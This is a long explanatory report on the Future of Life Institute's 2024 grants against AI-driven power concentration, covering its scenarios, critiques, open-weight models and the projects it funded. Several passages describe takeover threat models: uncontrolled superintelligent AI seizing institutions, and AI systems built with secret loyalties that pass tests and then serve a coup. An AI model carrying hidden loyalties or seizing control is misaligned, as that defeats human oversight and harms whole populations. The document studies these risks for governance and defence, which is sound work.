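# The Future of Life Institute's 2024 grant program on AI-driven power concentration

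## What FLI offered and the futures it warned of

In July 2024 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, offered up to $4 million for projects to counter AI-driven power concentration. Here, power concentration means that control over resources, information or political authority ends up in very few hands. FLI published the offer as a request for proposals, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* ("the call"), and later funded 13 projects under it.

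### Who FLI is and who pays for it

FLI was founded in 2014 and is best known for a 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause on advanced AI development. The power concentration call came out of its Futures program, which, according to FLI's *Annual Report 2024*, uses storytelling, scenario planning, research and forecasting to identify good futures that technology could bring and the policies and institutions that would lead to them. The program's earlier grants were small. In a July 2024 press release, FLI (2024) announced 16 awards of $15,000 each, for research on AI and the UN's development goals and for designs of global institutions to govern AI. The power concentration call offered more than sixteen times the $240,000 total of those awards.

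Most of the money came from Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In 2021 he made FLI a large unconditional gift, part of which serves as an endowment. He gave SHIB, a cryptocurrency token, and expected FLI to be able to sell only $10–25 million of it. FLI cashed out about $500 million, according to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires?*. On its *Finances* page, FLI calls Buterin its largest donor "by far" and says he has no role in its decisions. FLI refuses money from governments, Big Tech and companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. Buterin has since criticized FLI's turn to political advocacy, arguing that coordinated politics with big pools of money can produce authoritarian results without anyone intending them, which is an awkward criticism for a funder of work against concentrated power.

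In 2024 FLI took in about $85,000 and spent $17.4 million, covering the difference from its endowment. Spending rose to $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants. In FLI's *Financial Statements* for that year, a single donor accounts for 99% of revenue, and $45.2 million comes from the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit whose board includes FLI's executive director. FLI writes that funds "functioning as an endowment" covered its 2025 gap, so the Lightcone money is probably that endowment, held by a separate organization.

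### The terms and the timeline

FLI expected to award between $1 million and $4 million in total, with $100,000 to $500,000 for a typical project of up to three years. It would commit to only one year of funding at a time and required an interim report before each further installment. Applicants could come from any country, but had to work at a university, civil society organization or other nonprofit, or find a fiscal sponsor, a nonprofit that receives the money for them. Overhead could make up at most 15% of a grant. Outside experts were to review the proposals confidentially for relevance and expected impact, and a panel would then rank the proposals and adjust their budgets.

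FLI pays some grants itself and recommends others to a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity that does its own checks and is legally the grantor. FLI therefore publishes an "amount recommended" for each project, which may not equal the amount paid so far.

Emilia Javorsky, who directs the Futures program, presented the call in *Emilia Javorsky on how AI Concentrates Power* (2024), an FLI podcast episode released on 11 July. The first round of review began at the end of that month. FLI announced a second-round deadline of 15 September in its newsletter at the start of August, *New $4 million grants program!*, and Northwestern University's listing of the call gave the same date. FLI later moved the deadline to 31 October.

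### Three kinds of power in one group's hands

FLI describes three kinds of power. The first is ownership of a decisive share of the world's money, labor or materials, or just the ability to exploit them. The second is control of public attention, media narratives or the algorithms that determine what people see. The third is firm control of political authority. Powerful groups in the past have held some mix of these. FLI's central claim is that AI would give one group "cross-domain power", meaning control of all three at once.

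The call only briefly explains how power of one kind leads to power of the others. Javorsky gave more detail on the podcast (transcribed in FLI's *Emilia Javorsky on how AI Concentrates Power*). Her clearest example is labor. Companies have always had to hire people, who could leave or refuse. Once chips can do a human worker's tasks, a single company could control a workforce as well as a product. AI companions that play on their users' emotions would give the same company power over attention, and lobbying already gives it power over the rules. She said many of the labs see AI as a winner-take-all contest whose winner could take over most of the economy. FLI's *AI's Role in Reshaping Power Distribution* is more explicit about the economics, saying that automation may move value from labor to capital, and so to the large companies, investors and already strong nations that own the technology.

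Javorsky limited her claim to very large general-purpose systems, which only a handful of companies build, and thought other kinds of AI could spread power out. She also said that power could concentrate without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because the technology of 2024 was already taking society in that direction.

### The three scenarios

In the first scenario, a government uses AI to watch its population far more closely than human informants could and to flood social media with manipulative content. Citizens lose access to reliable facts and, as a result, any meaningful part in government. FLI writes that "truth decay" would be "locked in" and that democracy would collapse. Lock-in, a term also used in one of the funded projects, means that some feature of the world, such as who holds power, becomes fixed for a very long time.

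In the second scenario, companies hold that position. A few AI developers become monopolies with more power than elected governments, and whole industries and populations come to depend on them. People lose economic freedom and any assurance of a share in the benefits. The two scenarios can also merge. Javorsky described a surveillance state run by a private company, which extends across national borders because the company does.

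FLI says neither future could be undone because AI would leave most people "economically irrelevant and politically impotent". After that, it says, "There would be no going back." FLI doesn't explain the link, but its reasoning is presumably that people can push back against rulers and employers who need them. A strike hurts an owner who has no other workers, and a revolt succeeds when soldiers refuse to shoot. If machines do the work and the policing, the public loses this leverage.

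In the third scenario, no human is in charge. FLI reasons that an AI able to run large parts of politics, society and finance on someone's behalf could also run them without serving anyone. Uncontrolled superintelligent systems could quickly take over existing institutions and keep gathering resources for their own objectives. Everyone loses, including the people who built the systems, and the result is near-total disempowerment or extinction. Recovering from disempowerment would require overcoming an opponent more capable than any human institution. Unlike the first two scenarios, this one depends on superintelligence, so Javorsky's remark that present technology suffices does not apply to it.

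### What the call leaves out

FLI asserts that AI development is "on course" to concentrate power, but its call for proposals gives no data for the trend, no dates and no probabilities. Perhaps nobody should expect these from a call for proposals, but a reader who doubts the premise will find little in it to change their mind. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, no company earns as much as 1%, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. Wealth and authority are already very unequal, but a great deal would have to change for one group to hold most of either.

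Two longer accounts from 2025 describe what that something might be. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) first ask why economies and states serve ordinary people at all, a question FLI skips. They think deliberate control through votes, strikes and purchases is part of the reason, but the larger part is that these systems cannot run without people. Labor has received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, and that reason would be much weaker if the state were funded by taxes on AI profits. Past regimes could be brutal, but they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs because they depended on people, and AI could end that dependence.

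Kulveit and colleagues also explain why people would let this happen. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses to one that hands decisions to AI. Regulation and taxes burden human labor far more than AI labor. As people come to expect automation, they stop investing in skills, which speeds up the automation. The companies that gain then use their money to influence politics and culture, weakening the systems people might use to defend themselves just when people need them. The outcome may even look like prosperity. In what the researchers call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose their say over where the economy goes. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs.

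This scenario requires AI to keep improving, but it doesn't require a villain or a sudden takeover like the one in FLI's third scenario. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios that uses this one as a main example, observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress, an assumption FLI also makes.

The other account, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a very small group could deliberately seize a state, perhaps even an established democracy. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plot. The paper describes three ways AI could remove that need. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that the military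 later buys, and these systems would pass every test until the day of the coup. Or a few insiders could keep exclusive access to the best AI for weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy. FLI's first two scenarios go from powerful AI to a captured state without the steps in between, which these three routes would supply. The routes also show where to intervene, for example by auditing models for hidden loyalties or forbidding projects from giving one person sole access.

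*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) later put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The post was linked from the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend, so it excludes FLI's third scenario. It mixes gut feeling with a simple model, and the ranges are wide. The breakdown is more useful than the total. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and the two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. FLI presents the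 tyrannical state and the overgrown company as alternatives, but on this estimate an alliance between the two deserves at least as much attention.

### The competition objection

The best reason to doubt the trend is that several companies are building advanced AI and none has a large lead. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that, as of June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for a couple of years, and ChatGPT and Claude were fairly interchangeable. Customers who can switch are hard to exploit, and companies that sell close substitutes have to compete on price. Some of the pressure on prices comes from firms that don't depend on selling models. On the FLI podcast, Javorsky and the host, Gus Docker, discussed why Meta gave its models away. Free models help its main products, Facebook and Instagram,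 and hurt competitors whose business is the model itself. Users benefit from this competition, and FLI itself lists competitive markets among the remedies.

Cotra argues that the AI race, though close now, may not stay close. Once AI does much of the work of AI research, the same lead in time becomes a much larger lead in capability. Suppose, for illustration, that one company is four months ahead. If capability doubles every four months, its systems are twice as capable as its rival's. If research speeds up so that capability doubles about every two weeks, the same lead amounts to eight doublings, and its systems are 256 times as capable. Law enforcement and the military might then have to rely on the company's AI for protection against that same AI. The company could also keep its best model to itself, and customers could not then judge its lead from the prices and choices they see.

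The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) reported in October that the head of OpenAI had also described this outcome, as one of three possible endgames for superintelligence. In it, a single company becomes strong enough to shut out every rival and "melt everyone else's GPUs". His description isn't evidence that the outcome is likely, but it makes the scenario harder to dismiss as an outsider's fantasy.

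How far the reply succeeds depends on how fast AI speeds up its own development, as Cotra says. If progress continues at a steady pace, a lead of a few months won't grow, and FLI's second scenario looks weak. The objection is much weaker against the other two scenarios. A government that wants to watch its citizens can buy from several competing suppliers as easily as from one. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition itself drives people out of the economy, so a market with ten evenly matched developers could push them out as surely as a monopoly could.

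Cotra points out that keeping the developers evenly matched would also tighten the race, leaving each company less time to make its systems safe and raising the risk that AI itself takes control. She would rather require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with a third party checking both.

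## The responses FLI asked for and those it ruled out

FLI's call suggested 13 topics, and applicants could also propose others. Eleven of the 13 each aim at one of four changes, and the other two are about getting good ideas into wide use.

| What a project would change | Topics FLI suggested |
| --- | --- |
| Who owns AI and whose interests it serves | Public AI; AI assistants loyal to individuals |
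| How many people control AI, without spreading dangerous systems | Safe decentralization; when open source has reduced or increased concentration; responsible open release |
| Who gets the gains | Redistribution beyond taxation; incentives to distribute benefits instead of maximizing profit; ways to turn AI insights into products people need; economic, cultural and political forces that favor broad prosperity |
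| How people make and enforce decisions together | New ways to find out what the public wants; legal action against abuses of power |
| Whether good ideas spread | Scaling up small pilots; getting enough people to adopt decentralized tools |

### What the topics would mean in practice

Public AI is AI developed and deployed outside the usual corporate form, with more public control and accountability. On the FLI podcast, Javorsky imagined a national project, like the Manhattan Project, that would belong to a country's citizens. Switzerland already has something close to this. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a public consortium there trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), the data and the training code. Public ownership isn't safe by itself, and a lot depends on the accountability,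 because the surveillance scenario FLI fears also involves a state with its own powerful AI.

Projects that spread control of AI face a trade-off, because they can also give more criminals access to powerful models. One example is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Anthropic called it a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest here. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, also writes that users can remove the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The developer of a closed model can screen requests and ban abusive customers, but it can do neither once people have the weights. FLI wanted technical and social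 release schemes that account for this risk. One candidate is the policy Anthropic supported in July 2026 of requiring safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, without banning open weights.

Javorsky discussed a windfall clause as a way to share the gains from AI. Under such a clause, a company promises to distribute money to people around the world if it ever captures a set share of GDP. FLI's Futures program was working on a related idea, the Windfall Trust, meant to provide a global safety net for people who lose their jobs to AI. Javorsky said a few companies had accepted the principle but nobody had a plan. Open questions included whether companies, governments or an independent trust would hand out the money, and how they would find the recipients. She wanted answers and commitments early because people rarely give up great power once they have it.

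Strict liability, one example of a legal remedy, makes a company pay for harm its product causes even if nobody can prove the company was careless. Javorsky argued that tech companies take growing risks partly because society bears the losses, and that liability would shift those losses back to the companies.

The two topics on adoption address a weakness of decentralized projects. Javorsky said many reach the prototype stage but few grow large enough to matter, because they lack the marketing team and budget that a company has.

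### What FLI would probably reject

FLI also described five kinds of proposal that it didn't expect to find compelling. It did not want projects that dismiss the speed of AI progress, the need for safety, or technical facts such as how easily a model's guardrails can be removed. This rules out critics of Big Tech who think powerful AI is mostly hype and enthusiasts for open models who think safety is mostly an excuse for monopoly.

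FLI was also unlikely to fund projects that simply "double-down" on existing checks against concentration. This would presumably exclude a general campaign for tougher antitrust enforcement, although Javorsky listed antitrust among the tools governments should use. FLI probably doubted that a small grant could add much to well-established tools, and it wanted new answers to problems specific to AI.

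FLI's idea of power is clearest in its refusal to equate "democratization" with making AI capabilities widely available. Millions of people can have access to a chatbot while the company that runs it alone controls its price, its rules and any changes to it.

FLI also ruled out projects likely to transfer power to AI systems, "even if decentralized". If thousands of independent AI agents ran thousands of institutions, there would be no monopolist, but people would still have lost control, as in FLI's third scenario. So FLI wants power to be both widely distributed and held by humans. Finally, FLI excluded work in which AI is neither a cause of the problem nor part of the solution. General campaign finance reform would not qualify, even if it greatly reduced the concentration of power.

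### Why FLI thinks open source is not enough

In its call, FLI says that open source is not an adequate remedy for concentrated power. Its main argument is that the leading technology companies gained enormous power before generative AI, even though most core technology products had open-source alternatives. FLI adds that the benefits of openness often go to whoever has the most resources. It concludes that open source may make some companies less dependent on others, but does little for the general public.

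On the podcast, Javorsky called the idea that openness solves the problem of concentrated power "power washing" and gave more reasons against it. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so small organizations can adapt an open model but can't build a rival to it. The company that publishes a model also benefits, because outside developers do free research that it can use in its own products. Openness makes it harder to hold anyone liable for harm, and competition from a free model pushes other companies to move faster and cut corners.

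She said open models had been extremely helpful to academics, including safety researchers who need to experiment on something close to the state of the art. She thought most models should be open as long as they are safe, and described openness as "helpful, but not sufficient".

### The case for open weights

Most of the current debate is about open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, although developers often keep the training data private. In July 2026 supporters of these models published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organizations had signed by early August. They argue that competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They say that letting many organizations build on advanced models creates competition among chipmakers, cloud providers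 and app developers as well as model developers, and that customers keep control of their data and aren't locked in to one supplier. The signatories admit that nobody can recall a model after release, but they think relying on a few closed models is dangerous too, because these become single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect.

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, makes a more political argument in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026). A dissident who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude sends her plans to a company, which can read them and may have to give them to a government. Closed models also usually require a credit card from a trusted bank, which billions of people lack. A model on her own laptop avoids both problems. Gladstein concedes that running AI locally is still in its early stages and that models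 small enough for a phone can't yet power the assistants activists need. Even so, FLI's comparison with commercial software misses this benefit, because a tool can help people resist a government without reducing any company's market share.

### Who uses open models, and who gains

Open models are popular with developers. In Mozilla's 2026 survey, 79% of respondents used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models processed 29% of the tokens (small chunks of text) passing through the company's service in June, up from 11% in April.

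Large US businesses, by contrast, get about 88% of the AI they use through programming interfaces from three providers, according to *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (World Economic Forum, 2026), an article by an employee of Reflection, which develops open models. Fortune (2026) reported that only 6.1% of businesses that spent money on AI in July paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January. Spending figures leave out companies that run downloaded models themselves.

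The supply of open models is concentrated too. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 942 million of these, or 46%. In February it was the basis for 69% of new adaptations. Downloads are a rough measure because automated systems download the same files repeatedly. But the lead has passed from Mistral to Meta's Llama to Qwen in under three years. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, Meta's share of open-model traffic fell from 37% to zero in the year to January 2026. A company that can lose its lead that fast doesn't have much of a monopoly, which is good evidence for the letter's claim about competition.

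Companies that use open models benefit most clearly. At Vercel, the 29% of tokens from open models made up less than 4% of spending, so they cost at most about a tenth as much per token as closed ones. Airbnb uses customized Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Both Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). As FLI predicted, some companies have become less dependent on others, but they can also acquire new dependencies. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model could take six months. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.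 A company keeps any weights it has already downloaded, but it may not get the next version.

Companies that supply chips and hosting also gain. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* predicts that businesses will adopt open models faster than they learn to run them, which means renting them from a hosting company. Nvidia sells the chips, whoever made the model. Javorsky explained that cheap models should increase demand for chips, just as cheap gasoline makes cars more attractive. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, for $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to use it. Even if Nvidia keeps that promise, one of the most powerful companies in AI will own the site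 that distributes most open models. Gladstein notes that when Huang briefly resigned as head of Nvidia, industry insiders feared that American support for open weights might weaken.

A Mozilla survey reported by Business Standard (2026) is evidence against FLI's claim that openness favors the richest. Success at putting open models into production rises only from 53% at small companies to 57% at large ones, while company size matters much more for closed models. Large companies can buy the support that makes closed models work, but open models are about equally awkward to use at companies of any size.

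Kelkar (2026), however, argues in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* that the free software movement set out to give computer users freedom and ended up giving it to developers. Open models also seem to be giving freedom to developers, including small companies, rather than to users, apart from cases like Gladstein's activists. FLI's conclusion therefore holds up, though it understates how much open models help competition and privacy. The evidence also covers markets far better than politics. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) begins to answer FLI's question of when openness helps by applying standard measures of market concentration to Hugging Face downloads. Nobody has comparable numbers on whether open models weaken or strengthen governments, which can download them as easily as dissidents can.

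Mozilla estimates that open models also trail closed ones in capability by about four months. That is a small disadvantage for most business tasks. But if AI speeds up its own development as Cotra describes, four months could become a decisive lead, and open models would do little to stop the company that held it.

### How Longview's call differs

Longview Philanthropy, another nonprofit funder, made a similar offer in 2026 with its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July. The request covers the possibility that AI will let a small group gain "durable control over the lives of everyone else". Longview expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year. It wanted useful results within months because it thinks hard-to-reverse steps could plausibly come within five years. It also accepted for-profit companies and offered money to individuals who want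 to move into the field.

FLI and Longview both think AI-driven concentration of power could become permanent, and both want applicants to take rapid AI progress seriously. They both ask for AI assistants that are faithful to their users, tools for public deliberation and ways to redistribute income. Longview is more willing to fund defenses that aren't specific to AI, since general checks and balances also protect against takeovers.

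Several of Longview's twelve priorities have no counterpart in FLI's list, including the secret loyalties described in *AI-Enabled Coups*. As a defense, Longview suggests using an independent registry to record a hash of each model's weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. An army could then check that it was running the model inspectors had tested. The check would not help if inspectors had missed a loyalty already in the model. Longview also warns that governments could misuse such mechanisms to control how companies train AI.

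Law-following AI, which Cotra also favors, is hard to specify. Suppose a model predicts that a court would declare a seemingly valid order unlawful. Obeying may help a coup, but refusing means acting on its own prediction of how judges would rule. Longview wants chains of command for autonomous weapons that avoid giving a few people control of a whole fighting force. It also wants developers to set public red lines on which systems they will provide to governments and under what conditions.

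FLI's list also has no topic on overseeing governments' use of AI, protecting people from mass surveillance or building computing capacity in democracies. Longview doesn't list public AI or open-weight models as priorities. Broadly, FLI asked who should own AI and share its benefits, while Longview concentrated on how someone might use it to take over. The 2025 research on AI-enabled coups came out between the two calls and may explain part of the difference, since Longview describes nearly the same three routes to power as that research. But FLI did not limit itself to its list and later funded a review of mass surveillance laws.

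## Funded projects that investigate or measure concentration

FLI recommended $5,641,029 for its 13 projects, about 41% more than the $4 million it had advertised. OpenMined's share is $1,661,750, more than three times the top of the range FLI expected for a typical grant. The other twelve total $3,979,279, just under the advertised $4 million, though this may be a coincidence. FLI gives no reason on the program's page for exceeding the advertised amount.

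| Recipient | Amount recommended | Project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenMined | $1,661,750 | A way for data owners to answer AI queries and get paid |
| Project Libertas | $395,600 | Probably a review of surveillance law |
| CalMatters | $350,000 | Investigations and data on who controls AI |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | $315,975 | Articles on how AI developers gain power |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $242,981 | National security in AI antitrust cases |
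| Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative | $157,565 | An index of AI-enabled power concentration |
| Formation Research | $80,300 | Forecasts and tests for lock-in |
| Six others, including the Center for AI Safety, Mila and the Peace Research and Education Program | $2,436,858 together | Various, including model safeguards and defenses against manipulation |
| All 13 | $5,641,029 | |

Four of these figures appear in grant notices FLI published in July 2025: *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025), *CalMatters* (2025), *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* (2025) and *Formation Research* (2025). The rest come from an April 2026 copy of FLI's list.

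Six of the projects mainly investigate or measure concentration. If Project Libertas is doing the surveillance review, the six share $1,542,421, less than OpenMined alone gets. That is a fairly small share of the funding for work the program badly needs, since FLI asserted in its call that AI is concentrating power but gave no data for the trend.

### An index of AI-enabled power concentration

The Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative, a group that works on extreme risks, is trying to supply some of that data through a project led by Keir Reid. The team plans a framework for measuring the risk of authoritarian uses of AI, a record of AI's role in autocratization (a country's shift toward unchecked rule), and an index that covers every type of government. Including mature democracies makes sense if, as *AI-Enabled Coups* argues, a small group could seize power even there.

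A related paper that Reid co-wrote gives some idea of what Reid might count. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025), published six weeks before FLI's notice, says that city-wide face recognition, real-time removal of social media posts and "pre-crime" dashboards all take in huge amounts of data, reach conclusions by methods nobody can inspect, and make decisions with no human involved. The researchers want their field to work on privacy protection, models whose reasoning people can check, and tools that help the public resist surveillance.

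Barez and colleagues also say that hardly anyone has measured how widely safeguards are used. They add that public-sector AI systems "almost never" come with safeguards switched on, but this claim is hard to support with so few measurements. An index could help measure safeguard use. The paper came out before FLI's notice, so it isn't evidence of what the grant has produced.

Any such index has to combine measures that have no common unit. Suppose country A scores 80 out of 100 for AI surveillance and 20 for weakness of its courts, while country B scores 40 and 70. B looks more dangerous if the two measures count equally, at 55 to 50, but A does if surveillance makes up 70% of the score, at 62 to 49. Averaging also assumes that good courts can make up for heavy surveillance, which is one of the things a reader would want to learn from the index. Validating the index would take years of data,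 to see whether high scores come before a loss of democracy.

Missing data could also distort the ranking. A democracy with public purchasing records and a free press may look worse than a dictatorship that publishes nothing. AI's own contribution is hard to isolate, because many countries became less free before they had any useful AI, and a government that bought AI may have been tightening control already. Comparing similar countries that adopted the same technology at different times would help, if there are enough of them.

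Simple counts within one country, such as the number of cities that use face recognition or the number of agencies that can search the results without a warrant, would be easier to trust than the overall score. Citizens could learn something from a yearly rise in either count, regardless of how anyone weights it. But an index of governments would still miss much of FLI's second scenario, because it has no entry for a company that operates in a hundred countries.

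### Forecasting lock-in

Formation Research wants to estimate the probability of lock-in, which is a harder measurement problem because lock-in may never have happened. Alfie Lamerton started the organization to reduce that risk. In September 2024, it received £4,000 from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses. Its undated funding pitch, *Minimising Lock-In Risk*, describes a one-year plan in which Lamerton would do most or all of the work.

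The pitch gives two examples of lock-in. In one, an AI gains strategic control of humanity and prevents anyone from interfering with its goal. In the other, a dictator uses AI to live longer and watch the whole world. Lamerton planned to start with a statistical forecast that would give "the probability of lock-in by year Y", then use it to guide a benchmark, a standard set of tests, for language models. Lamerton hoped to get the benchmark into Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, so that the government could use it on leading models. Lamerton also planned to check and calibrate the forecast with simulations of several competing agents, based on game theory. FLI's summary of the funded project includes the forecast and the benchmark, and adds threat models (specific accounts of how lock-in could happen) and interventions.

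Lamerton compares the forecast to Ajeya Cotra's report on biological anchors, which estimated when transformative AI would arrive from the computing power needed to train it. Cotra could extrapolate measured trends, such as the falling price of computing, but lock-in has no comparable trend. A forecaster would probably have to multiply several guessed probabilities, such as the chances that AI becomes capable enough, that some group uses it to take control, and that the group's control then lasts. If each could reasonably be anywhere from 10% to 50%, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 12.5%, a 125-fold range.

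Nobody can check the forecast's calibration in the usual way either. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance, but there is only one human future, and even a regime that has lasted fifty years might fall in the fifty-first. Simulations can usefully show which assumptions matter most, but they can't replace the missing outcomes, because how often simulated agents end up in lock-in depends on the goals and options the programmer gave them.

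The benchmark could measure something real but narrower, such as whether a model will help a user plan to cancel elections. A good score would describe how the model behaves when tested, but the danger to the world also depends on who has the model and who can stop them. The benchmark's designers would also need to decide which kinds of permanence are bad. Formation Research defines lock-in as long-lasting stability of features that are "typically negative", but a permanent ban on slavery is also meant to be stable, and a model that helps defend one shouldn't lose points.

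Lamerton accepts that the modeling may not support any strong claim, in which case the organization would look for other ways to reduce the risk. One of its goals was for the UK government to name lock-in as a key risk in an official publication. Meeting that goal would be a success for advocacy, but it would not show that the forecast was correct.

### When national security should count in antitrust cases

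The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, is working with the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), an independent legal research organization (LawAI, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026), on a framework for when and how national security should count in antitrust decisions involving AI companies. According to FLI's summary, federal agencies lack adequate guidance on how to weigh competition against national security in these decisions.

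The US government wanted a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser and limit its AI investments, and Google told the Justice Department that these measures could harm national security. IST's Gabrielle Tran told Ilsley-Greene (2025), in *Q&A*, that companies facing antitrust cases will increasingly make such arguments, because private firms do most of the AI research that matters for security. She also said that antitrust law is about competition and consumer welfare, and that courts have treated security as secondary unless it directly affects competition.

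An older study supports her. *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust*, from Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, examined US antitrust cases over the past century. National security came up often, but when it conflicted with economic considerations, the economic ones were given more weight as time went on. The study also found that the president plays an important part in settling such conflicts, so the precedents may offer little protection if a president sides with the company.

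The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) describes a narrower project on its page, *AI Antitrust and National Security*, than FLI does. The project covers only remedies, meaning what a court orders after the government wins an antitrust case. A court might break up a company, make its products work with competitors' products, or make it share data. Any of these could have side effects. For instance, if a lab had to share sensitive technology with five rivals, thieves would have five more places to steal it from. IST takes no position on how many AI companies there should be, and doesn't want security to override economic concerns or exempt anyone from scrutiny.

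This caution probably makes the work more acceptable to courts, but it leaves out the agency's decision whether to sue, where a security argument could help a powerful company most. If an agency decides not to sue an important military supplier, there is no remedy to design. That decision may matter more for now. In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quoted Ryan Baasch, a senior White House economic official, as saying that concentration in AI "does not seem to be a problem here right now". He pointed to at least five leading labs that keep overtaking one another.

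Antitrust law can also hinder safety work. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that company lawyers hesitate to let researchers contact their counterparts at other labs about security problems, because the law on cooperation between competitors is unclear. It cites a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predates the grant and makes much the same point. IST does not appear to have published a finished framework, and its project page doesn't mention FLI or the Institute for Law & AI.

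### Surveillance and emergency powers

Another legal project examines the concentration of power in governments, which FLI's list of suggested topics mostly left out. Its researchers are reviewing laws and programs on AI-enabled mass surveillance through existing literature and expert interviews. They want to combine terrorism studies, security research and research on emergency powers, the extra authority governments take during a crisis. The project should identify the most likely routes to AI-enabled power concentration, the weak points in current systems of government, and reforms that could prevent or limit abuse.

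FLI doesn't name the recipient in this summary. The summaries are listed alphabetically by recipient, and this one's position leaves two candidates, Project Libertas and the Peace Research and Education Program. Project Libertas seems more likely from its name, but that is a guess. Until the recipient is confirmed, nobody can tie a particular publication to the grant.

Combining these fields is a good idea. A government that gains surveillance powers after a terrorist attack may keep them once the danger has passed, and AI makes those powers increasingly useful because software can search recordings that no police force had the staff to watch. The method is better at finding such routes to concentrated power than at ranking them. Emergencies that ended in abuse attract more research than those that ended on schedule, and experts on abuse will naturally remember the bad ones. To judge which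 scenarios are "most likely", the researchers would need to examine a full set of emergency declarations, including the uneventful ones.

### Reporting on AI developers

FLI also funded CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California politics, and its technology site, The Markup, to investigate who controls AI development and build datasets that map patterns of influence. They will also expand Digital Democracy, CalMatters' tool for following legislators, to track AI companies' campaign contributions and lobbying and show how these companies shape legislation. California suits this work because many of the leading AI developers have their headquarters there.

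Records of contributions and registered lobbying are public, so the tracker's basic numbers should be much more reliable than an index or a lock-in forecast. Showing that the money shaped a law is harder, because companies tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, and a favorable vote after a donation might have happened anyway. An amendment that matches the wording a lobbyist asked for would be better evidence. Reporters can find such matches, but they wouldn't appear in a database of payments.

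Manhattan Project scientists founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, best known for its Doomsday Clock, in 1945. In October 2025, the Bulletin announced *The AI Power Trip*, a year-long series supported by FLI. The series looks at how the people and organizations developing AI are gaining control of government, information, energy and the military-industrial complex.

Jeremy Hsu's *When it all comes crashing down* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025), which credits FLI's support, argues that the AI boom is a bubble. Large tech companies were each spending $72 billion to $125 billion a year on chips and data centers. The consulting firm Bain estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion in annual revenue to pay for the expansion and would fall $800 billion short.

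Hsu's sources doubt that a crash would reduce concentrated power. After the dot-com crash, newcomers could buy cheap internet fiber that lasted for decades, but AI chips lose most of their economic value within a few years. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton argues that a glut of old chips wouldn't help newcomers much against large companies that can afford the latest ones. A government bailout would mostly benefit wealthy shareholders, at taxpayers' expense.

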